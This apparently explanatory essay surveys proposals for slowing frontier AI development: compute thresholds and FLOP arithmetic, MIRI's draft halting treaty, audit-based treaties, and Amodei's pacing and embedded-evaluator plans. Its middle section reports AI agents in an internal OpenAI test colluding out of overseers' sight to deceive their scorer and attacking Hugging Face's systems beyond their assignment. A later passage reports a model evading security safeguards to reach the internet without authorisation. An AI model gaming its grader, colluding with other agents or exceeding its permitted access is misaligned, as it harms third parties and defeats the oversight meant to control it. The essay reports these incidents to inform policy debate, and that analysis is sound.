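# What would make an international slowdown of frontier AI development hold, and how a badly designed agreement could make outcomes worse

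## What a slowdown would restrict and why it is now being discussed

A slowdown of frontier AI development is any reduction in the rate at which the most capable general-purpose AI systems improve, whether several parties agree on it or one adopts it alone. A handful of companies, nearly all in the United States or China, do most of the work of developing these systems. Supporters of a slowdown mostly want more time for safety research and government oversight, which they think have fallen behind. They disagree about what to restrict, and understanding the disagreement requires some knowledge of how developers build a frontier model and where the computing power goes.

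### How developers build a frontier model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. In pretraining, developers run an enormous collection of text, images and other data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, reports that this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. That many expensive chips in one project are hard to hide, which is why proposals for a slowdown often begin with pretraining.

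Post-training turns the resulting base model into something useful. Developers train it further on chosen examples, or let it attempt tasks and reward outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, such as a correct calculation. This takes less computing power ("compute") than pretraining but a lot of human labour. According to the same assessment, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when the model is used, and less from model size. A rule that counted only pretraining would miss these gains. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) describes an alternative in which inspectors measure how much more capable a model becomes during post-training and forbid the training environments that produce too large a jump.

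Running a finished model is called inference. Every answer uses chip time, and "reasoning" models use more because they write out intermediate steps first. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development. A ban on inference would take existing products away from their users, so even strict proposals tend to leave most of it unrestricted. Many researchers worry instead about inference inside the companies, where models now write code and run experiments to develop their successors. This is called automated AI research, or recursive self-improvement. The AI Frontiers proposal would let inspectors limit how long AI agents work unsupervised, monitor the compute used for internal inference, and stop AI systems from starting training runs themselves.

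Companies also run research experiments that outsiders rarely see. Before a final training run, they test ideas at small scale, generate synthetic training data, and train models that they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only 9.6% going to the final runs of released models. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. These estimates cover only three companies and measure spending rather than computation. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a somewhat higher share of the computation.

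A limit on the size of the largest training run leaves most research spending untouched, and a company could use that money to find methods that get more capability from a run of permitted size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) therefore combines a cap on training with restrictions on research. Research is much harder to define in a treaty than compute, and harder to observe.

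### Counting training compute

The usual unit for such rules is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The total for a training run is a simple product:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × running time in seconds

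The share of the peak is always below one, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Take 1,000 chips of the class of Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick for AI hardware. Each can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak. If the developer achieves 40% of that, the cluster performs

1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^17 operations per second,

and it reaches a total of 10^24 FLOP after

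10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^17) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

The 40% is an assumption, and the length of the run depends on it. For the H800, a chip with the same peak speed but slower connections, Denain and Wu assume between 15% and 35% in pretraining, which would stretch the run to between 33 and 77 days. If the engineers use a coarser number format, the peak rises to about 1.5 × 10^15 operations a second, and at 40% the run takes 19 days. An inspector who has counted the chips in a building therefore knows the most its owner could have computed since the last visit, but not what the owner did compute.

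A training run of 10^24 FLOP is small by frontier standards. The largest run listed in Epoch AI's overview of trends, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The 1,000 chips in the example would need some 40 years for a run that size, and 100,000 would need about five months. OpenAI alone had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, so Grok 4's record is unlikely to last. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $1 million to $2 million at the rental prices Denain and Wu assume, $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. A limit at this level would therefore bind many organisations that are not frontier developers.

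### Pauses, compute thresholds and pacing

"Pause", "threshold" and "pacing" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. A pause stops a defined activity for a time, such as all training above a certain size. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, separates strict thresholds, above which training is prohibited, from regulated ones, above which a developer needs a licence or must accept monitoring.

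Four of the eight proposals in the survey give numbers. Their strict limits on total training compute range from 10^24 FLOP, the figure Scher and colleagues chose, to 10^27, a thousand times higher. The lowest limit would forbid training a new model at even a hundredth of Grok 4's scale. The highest is twice Grok 4's total, which would leave room for about five more months of growth at a rate of fivefold a year. Two of the proposals also cap the speed of computation, to limit how soon a developer who cheats could reach any given total. These caps are 10^19 and 10^20 operations a second, or about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s at peak speed.

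Pacing lets training continue but slows it so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive says he wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators to confirm that they have, without halting training (Amodei, 2026). Many developers find this easier to accept than a pause, but it is much less definite. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, a discussion for the Carnegie Endowment, Anton Leicht points out that the industry has yet to agree on what "paced" development would be (Leicht and Singer, 2026). The standard might concern model capabilities, compute allocation, or how a company divides its resources between serving current models and building new ones. An inspector with good access can check whether a training run passed 10^25 FLOP, but can't check whether a company has gone slowly enough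 until the industry settles on a measure.

### How the question became live

As early as March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter called for a six-month moratorium on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Developers kept training more powerful systems, and current ones far exceed the original GPT-4. Amodei still thinks a pause would have made little sense at the time, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

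By the summer of 2026 that objection had become much weaker. In June Anthropic published research reporting that its Claude models wrote the large majority of the code added to its codebase. In July an incident at OpenAI alarmed people inside and outside the AI companies. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent must exploit a software flaw. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest outside account of what followed. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

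They found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Because of an oversight in the benchmark, many of these agents had impossible tasks, and they began working together on ways to deceive the program that scored them. About 700 went on to attack the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assignment and joined it anyway. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked, whereas early press reports had said they wanted to steal the test answers. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the three investigators,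 attributes only about 5% of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released.

METR acknowledged limits to its investigation. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They also agreed with OpenAI not to examine the company's safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. The report is good evidence of what the agents under investigation did in one week, but only weak evidence of how often such behaviour occurs.

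The setting of the incident matters as much as its scale for the design of a slowdown. It happened during internal testing, and OpenAI said it had never intended to release the research model, so rules on public releases would not have applied. A compute threshold would have prevented the incident only if it had been low enough to keep OpenAI from training the model.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that asks only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It had 1,134 signers on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and nearly 1,400 by mid-September, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies.

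The signers did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they want to be able to slow down later, with a third party to support them, but do not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Neither the US nor the Chinese government has taken up the idea so far.

### The fear of slowing down alone

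The signers also named the main obstacle, which is that each company and each country "is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". A developer may keep racing even if it and its rival both think the race is dangerous and would prefer that both slow down. A developer that slows alone will lose customers and influence, and its less careful rival may build the dangerous system anyway. The fear of slowing alone is stronger between states, because military power is at stake.

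Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' situation to the prisoner's dilemma. The comparison is exact only if each developer would rather race even when certain that its rival has slowed. In that case assurance is not enough, and an agreement needs penalties or rewards that make developers prefer to slow down. If a developer would slow down once it was sure of the others, the problem is mistrust, and reliable inspection could solve much of it.

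John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may become necessary. A developer that knows its rivals share its worries has less reason to assume they will race, though it still cannot see what they are doing with their chips.

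## The case for a treaty that halts frontier training

Some supporters of a slowdown doubt that anyone can make much more capable AI safe in the time available, and want governments to stop its development everywhere. The most detailed plan for this is the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the source of the 10^24 FLOP limit mentioned above. Its four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. They released it in November 2025 and published it in conference proceedings in July 2026. The draft has fifteen articles, with commentary and precedents drawn mostly from arms control.

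### Why the authors want a halt

The draft would prohibit artificial superintelligence (ASI), which its authors describe as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The legal definition is narrower: an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that ability, so another clause matters more in practice. Under it, the parties would presume that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build ASI.

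The case for a halt starts from the leading companies' stated aim of building AI that can do anything a human can. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI's researchers write that they would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. Developers do not write goals into such a system, and no one can yet adjust its weights by hand to give it a particular goal. Current models sometimes lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' efforts to stop this. Developers can correct these faults while systems are weaker than people, but they might have no chance to correct a system able to overpower people. MIRI's researchers therefore expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade.

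Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of extinction is reason enough to stop, even for governments that don't share that confidence. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least that probability to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Governments impose strict rules on nuclear power for much smaller risks. But the 10% is a summary of opinion, and Scher and colleagues leave to other works the full argument that alignment (making an AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend) is hard. Even a risk that large justifies a halt only if the halt would remove much of it without creating comparable dangers, which depends heavily on the treaty's design.

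Support for prohibition extends well beyond MIRI. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

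The paper argues that only a global halt would work. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the two countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years.

### Training limits below existing models

Under the draft, anyone may train a model using less than 10^22 FLOP without asking permission. For training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must first submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute, and may use only methods on an approved list. It also needs written permission from both the American and the Chinese inspectors at the site. Training above 10^24 FLOP is illegal unless the agreement's technical body makes an exception, for example for medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

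The draft would let existing models stay in use, including the 50 to 100 trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many have openly published weights, which no government could recall. The draft instead caps further training of these models at 10^23 FLOP, to prevent large gains from post-training.

New models would thus have to be trained with less compute than many that people already use. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the permitted compute, and Grok 4 about 500 times. The authors do not think models of that era were dangerous in the relevant sense. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the limit is still so low. Ideally the agreement would limit capabilities directly, but developers discover what a model can do only after training it, while they can calculate its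 training compute in advance.

Nobody knows how much compute ASI would require. Developers use "scaling laws" to predict from small experiments how accurately a larger model will predict text. But there is no dependable way to infer from that accuracy how well the model could, say, conduct AI research, and the predictions hold only if algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff an unknown distance away, where the sensible response is to brake hard.

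The proposal also assumes that one or two years will pass before an agreement takes effect. It uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would after two years match one that had previously taken 9 × 10^24. A December 2025 analysis on MIRI's technical governance blog suggests that the compute needed to catch up with existing capabilities might fall as much as 60-fold a year. Any rate above about 22-fold would let a permitted run match Grok 4 within two years. The limit is therefore less severe than a comparison with today's models suggests, and it may not be severe enough. The proposal calls it a gamble that 10^24 FLOP will be too little to train ASI with the methods available when the agreement begins.

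Setting the compute threshold so low makes violations harder to detect, because inspectors would notice 100,000 chips working on a run of 10^26 FLOP far more easily than 1,000 chips working on one of 10^24.

### Controlling chips and research

Inspectors cannot enforce a compute limit unless they know where the chips are. The draft requires owners to keep any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many. If they run at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format, they reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. A developer with an undeclared cluster of this size could therefore avoid monitoring, but would need years to complete a banned run.

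Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Smaller clusters might have to move into shared facilities, where their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers do now. The draft gives governments 120 days to find and gather all the clusters it covers. The timeline in an appendix is slower, with governments expected to register clusters of 10,000 H100s on the first day and clusters of 100 by day 100, but those of about 16 only in the second year.

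Tracking new chips should be easier because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Inspectors would track each AI chip from the factory to a declared site, and factories they could not monitor would have to stop making such chips. Parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement, which would give those countries a reason to join. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China, even when the buyer was a party, because a country that later left the agreement could keep using the equipment to make chips for years.

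At declared sites, inspectors would use tools such as cameras and power measurements to check that chips were running existing models or doing other permitted work. Owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not check. The focus on training assumes that existing models cannot do much to advance AI research. Scher and colleagues considered this assumption reasonable in August 2025, but acknowledged that an agreement must also control inference, by more intrusive means, once models can substantially automate that research. The assumption became much harder to defend in June 2026, when Anthropic reported that its models write most of its new code.

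The draft also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on the design and manufacture of more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Its drafters say they dislike this part of their plan but see no way around it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the smallest cluster that inspectors have to find shrinks at the same rate, and eventually home computers become a concern. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, reduced the compute needed about sevenfold, or roughly two years of ordinary progress.

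The paper cites as a precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when private researchers produced it. Whether that rule is constitutional remains unsettled. AI knowledge is much more widely spread than nuclear knowledge was in 1946. The paper estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that 70,000 people attend the main conferences. Governments would face a large task in explaining to researchers what a ban covers, even before anyone tries to verify it.

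### Who decides, and what happens to violators

The United States and China would initially form an Executive Council, which could later admit other states. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work under a director-general. In an emergency, the director-general could change the compute limits for 30 days, after which the change would need the Council's approval.

All the Council's active decisions require consensus, including approving a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected secret site) and finding that a party has broken the rules. As long as the United States and China are the only members, each can block an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries run their own intelligence efforts and by giving them everything the technical body learns. It also lets any party act on credible evidence without the Council's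 permission. Compliance by the two countries would therefore depend largely on each one's ability to detect cheating by the other and its willingness to respond.

The response begins with a request for clarification, which the accused state must answer within five days. The Council can then demand extra monitoring or the surrender of hardware, and call for sanctions. As a last resort, parties may take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips to military strikes on AI facilities. A state that takes such action must publish its reasons, stop once the threat has ended, and not use the action to gain territory or change a regime. The other parties promise not to retaliate. A state that wants to leave the agreement must give a year's notice and remove or disable its large clusters, and parties may still take Protective Actions against it after it leaves.

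Scher and colleagues argue that states would use force against a threat this serious anyway, and that explicit rules would strengthen deterrence and make abuse less likely. They cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, whereas both founding members of the Council have them. It seems very unlikely that either would let the other bomb its data centres because a treaty permitted it.

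### A gradual start

MIRI does not expect governments to adopt all this at once. Its *Summary* describes a possible path that begins with a US-Chinese pledge not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, while each country starts tracking its own chips. The two countries would next set up secure channels between officials, exchange information about their most consequential systems and give notice of large training runs. They would then negotiate limits on training that each could verify, and jointly test the verification methods. MIRI's earlier research agenda, *AI governance to avoid extinction*, likewise proposed building an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to restrict AI, before a coordinated "Halt".

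The first steps resemble what AI company employees requested in July 2026, although most of those who signed the request wanted only the ability to slow down. A gradual approach also has drawbacks. The paper acknowledges that each year of delay spreads more chips around the world, reduces the compute that a dangerous model needs, and may bring models that call for controls on inference. According to the paper, the full agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it immediately, but further progress could make it less effective.

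### What the authors concede

Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would deprive people of benefits from more capable AI and impose losses on industry and financial markets. The United States would also give up its technological lead, which they estimate at only about six months.

Inspections could also expose commercial or military secrets. The draft would let staff examine training data only under supervision and forbid inspectors to remove storage devices. It also allows less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military data centres. This would make the agreement easier for governments to accept, but those sites would be an obvious place for a government to cheat.

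Governments could also abuse the power to track researchers and supervise data centres. The authors reply that the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. This argument is less persuasive to someone who thinks superintelligence is many decades away, and who may see the new surveillance powers as the greater danger.

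### A milder treaty based on audits

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a "conditional" treaty, in which crossing a compute threshold triggers audits instead of a ban. They would let AI safety institutes, public bodies like Britain's that test advanced models, set the threshold. Proposals they reviewed would start regulating at thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP.

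The institutes would evaluate each model above the threshold periodically during development, with some access to its internal workings. Accredited private firms could check the developer's information security and risk management. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, governments would have to make the developer pause. The rules would ideally cover military as well as civilian models. Unlike several other proposals, this one makes no exception for an international laboratory.

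Such a treaty would let developers keep training any model that passed its audits, and it would not need to restrict research. But it would work only if auditors could recognise danger in time. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that the science of evaluation is immature. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter a model's results, and no one can foresee every way a model might cause harm. The British institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Tests can also overstate danger, since a model that answers difficult biology questions may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. A government might hesitate to stop a valuable project on such evidence.

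MIRI worries more that a test may reveal a dangerous model too late for anyone to contain it. The OpenAI incident of July 2026 supports this worry somewhat, because the agents attacked another company's computers during an internal test. But the attack did not put the models beyond human control, and a regulator could respond to such cases by requiring better isolation during tests. If evaluations and containment improve quickly enough, the conditional treaty would give much of the protection of a halt with far fewer drawbacks.

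### Objections to halting now

One objection is that no major government wants such a treaty, and Scher and colleagues agree that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to sign one. MIRI replies that political will often appears suddenly, perhaps after a crisis or a near miss. That is a good reason to have a text ready, but little evidence that governments would choose this one.

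Others would prefer to prepare now and stop later. In the discussion around *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill writes that the option to slow AI development later would be "extremely valuable". He contrasts this with the immediate global halt proposed in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can reliably predict when models will become dangerous, and that once a dangerous model exists, governments must control its use as well as the training of new ones. Their answer best supports registering chips and training inspectors now, which MacAskill's option would also require. It supports an immediate halt only if the danger could arrive before governments had time to use that option.

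Societies have usually adapted to dangerous technologies by developing defences. Some proponents of a halt expect this to fail at least once with advanced AI, because some weapons, possibly including biological ones, are much cheaper to use than to defend against. Even where defence might eventually win, as in cybersecurity, attackers could have capable AI before defenders have fixed their systems.

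The length of the halt is also in dispute. Scher and colleagues want governments to be ready to maintain it for decades, until alignment research has a long record of success, though they accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially. A much shorter pause might be enough if AI systems could do the alignment research themselves, as some at the leading companies hope. Scher and colleagues accept that this might work if developers were far more cautious than they are today, but they fear that early systems will be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and that systems strong enough to solve it will be too dangerous to build first. Developers would also have to know that the AI was trying to help, or be able to get useful work from it even if it was not, and they doubt that anyone could justifiably be confident of either.

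## The case for slower development led by companies and democratic governments

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, shares MIRI's fear that developers could lose control of their systems, but he thinks they can avoid this without a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) and a sequel (30 November 2026), he proposes that the leading companies slow down together under rules that democratic governments enforce. Those governments would also seek an agreement with China.

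### Why Amodei wants to slow down

Amodei became convinced over the summer of 2026 that investing in safety research was no longer enough. He writes that AI had begun to advance drastically faster, mainly because models increasingly help build their successors. If nobody restrains this process, it could outrun developers' ability to understand and control their systems.

Amodei's other reason was the attack on Hugging Face in July. It did little economic damage, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. METR's investigation only partly supports this forecast, since it did not examine how quickly such abilities grow.

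Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent the time on alignment. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now observe these failures directly, which they could not do in 2023.

### Three steps short of a halt

The September essay proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take in order. In one, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators lasting access to its systems, much like an employee's. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei cites a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

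Until recently, outside testers often saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But METR's findings support this point, because an unreleased model produced most of the activity.

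Amodei also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Parts of such an agreement might conflict with antitrust law, so the companies would need government support. Finally, democratic governments would seek to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and that AI will bring great benefits, especially in medicine. He also believes that developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

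His disagreement with MIRI is largely about how long alignment research will take. Pacing might be enough if researchers need another year or two with current models, but it would only postpone the danger if they need decades. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tried to negotiate with China. Development would resume only if those talks failed, and then as slowly as the competition allowed.

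Amodei defends Anthropic's part in the race as a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on the others. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the same practices. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race towards better safety. He thinks this is a poor trade-off because even Anthropic's safety practices are badly inadequate.

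### Five principles for legislation

The November essay outlines a US law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay, summarises its five principles:

- Companies would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
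- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit would restrict the use of new models to build better ones.
- Developers could train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds only if safety and security had improved to match.

Amodei wants decisions to block to follow a defined administrative process, so that they are not arbitrary or secret. Lifland supports the power to block but expects disputes over its use, given the state of risk assessment. The capability thresholds have the same weakness as a treaty based on audits, which is that someone must judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research.

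Under Amodei's outline, states would mostly be free to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and a company that obeyed the federal law could still be sued for harm caused by its carelessness. Mowshowitz, though critical of much of the essay, strongly agrees with both positions.

### The speed limit on automated AI research

AI companies have used models for years to do routine work, such as writing code to filter training data. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, which would build the next one, without humans taking part in the work or understanding it. Amodei calls this "full" recursive self-improvement. He thinks that it may soon become possible and that no company should attempt it.

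The speed limit is a waiting period. After training a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", a company could not use it to improve future frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days. A qualified government agency could extend the wait substantially. The rule would not cap the size of training runs, and researchers could keep using older models in the meantime.

Regulators would need a way to decide which models are capable enough to trigger the wait. One candidate is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen, which OpenAI has begun to use to measure progress. Lower scores are better, and a perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next words. But perplexity mainly captures progress in pretraining, and much of the recent progress has come from post-training. A company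 could also make a series of small improvements, none large enough to trigger the wait.

Enforcing the speed limit would require distinguishing capability research from safety research. The same AI agent might repair a safety test and then a training program, and an outsider could not tell which it was doing without seeing the company's internal records. The limit therefore depends on evaluators embedded in the company or inspectors with similar access.

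Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In that model, a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new frontier model. The delay is still modest because research continues with the previous frontier model, which is only slightly weaker.

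Lifland similarly estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He generously assumes that the rule covers every incremental improvement, and he describes his estimates as highly uncertain. Both sets of estimates come from the same group's modelling, so they do not independently confirm each other.

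The estimated delays are much shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. In Gould and Bostock's results for the 60-day wait, each day of waiting produces about two days of delay. If that ratio held for longer waits, a year's delay would require a wait of about six months. The agency's power to extend the waiting period could therefore matter more than the period's initial length.

### What Anthropic has done since September

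Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in the September essay without waiting for its rivals. Six days later it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic acknowledges in the announcement that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

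In October, Anthropic gave six evaluators from METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. METR will publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions, but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

On 30 November Amodei announced further measures, which he describes as experiments and not permanent commitments. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable, though safety and security staff may still use it. Anthropic has also postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. It has paused the general release of new frontier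 models until it has better classifiers for detecting attempts at misuse.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei as calling the six-week delay "very substantial". The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic is taking a commercial risk, although its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. But Lifland's model estimates that the decision would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks this is a slight underestimate.

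### How OpenAI and Musk responded

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026) finds in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model evaded security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access.

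On the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for continued development, with limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would evolve, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each new capability threshold. This is close to Amodei's fifth principle. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, considers the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Evolving limits can restrain a company only if someone outside it decides when they change.

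According to Parekh, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI models, endorsed the September plan within hours, as did the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it. The endorsements committed the executives to little, and Leicht and Singer noted a few days later that the rest of the industry had engaged little with the substance of Amodei's ideas.

### Whether the leading company should set the pace

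In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but objects to letting the company winning the race write the rules. He argues that all the September proposals benefit Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they became inconvenient. Bank supervisors are effective because the law requires banks to admit them and regulators can impose heavy fines.

Karpf expects that evaluators without such backing would become dependent on the industry. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earned far less would eventually apply for those jobs, and matching the salaries would probably require funding from the industry's investors. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraudulent accounts it audited. Gyges (2026) adds in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*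 that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at will. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

The November essay answers part of this criticism. In it, Amodei warns against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves, and he proposes making embedded evaluators compulsory and letting the government block training. But *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Congress has passed no such law, so for now the evaluators are there at the company's invitation.

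Other critics object that the voluntary measures bind Anthropic to very little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if six more generations of models led to an uncontrollable one, waiting 14 days each time would gain at most 84 days. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do. Amodei answers that abstaining would leave the technology to less careful developers or authoritarian states. Lifland also wants much more, but sees some value in the 14-day wait as practice for a longer one.

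### The condition attached to China

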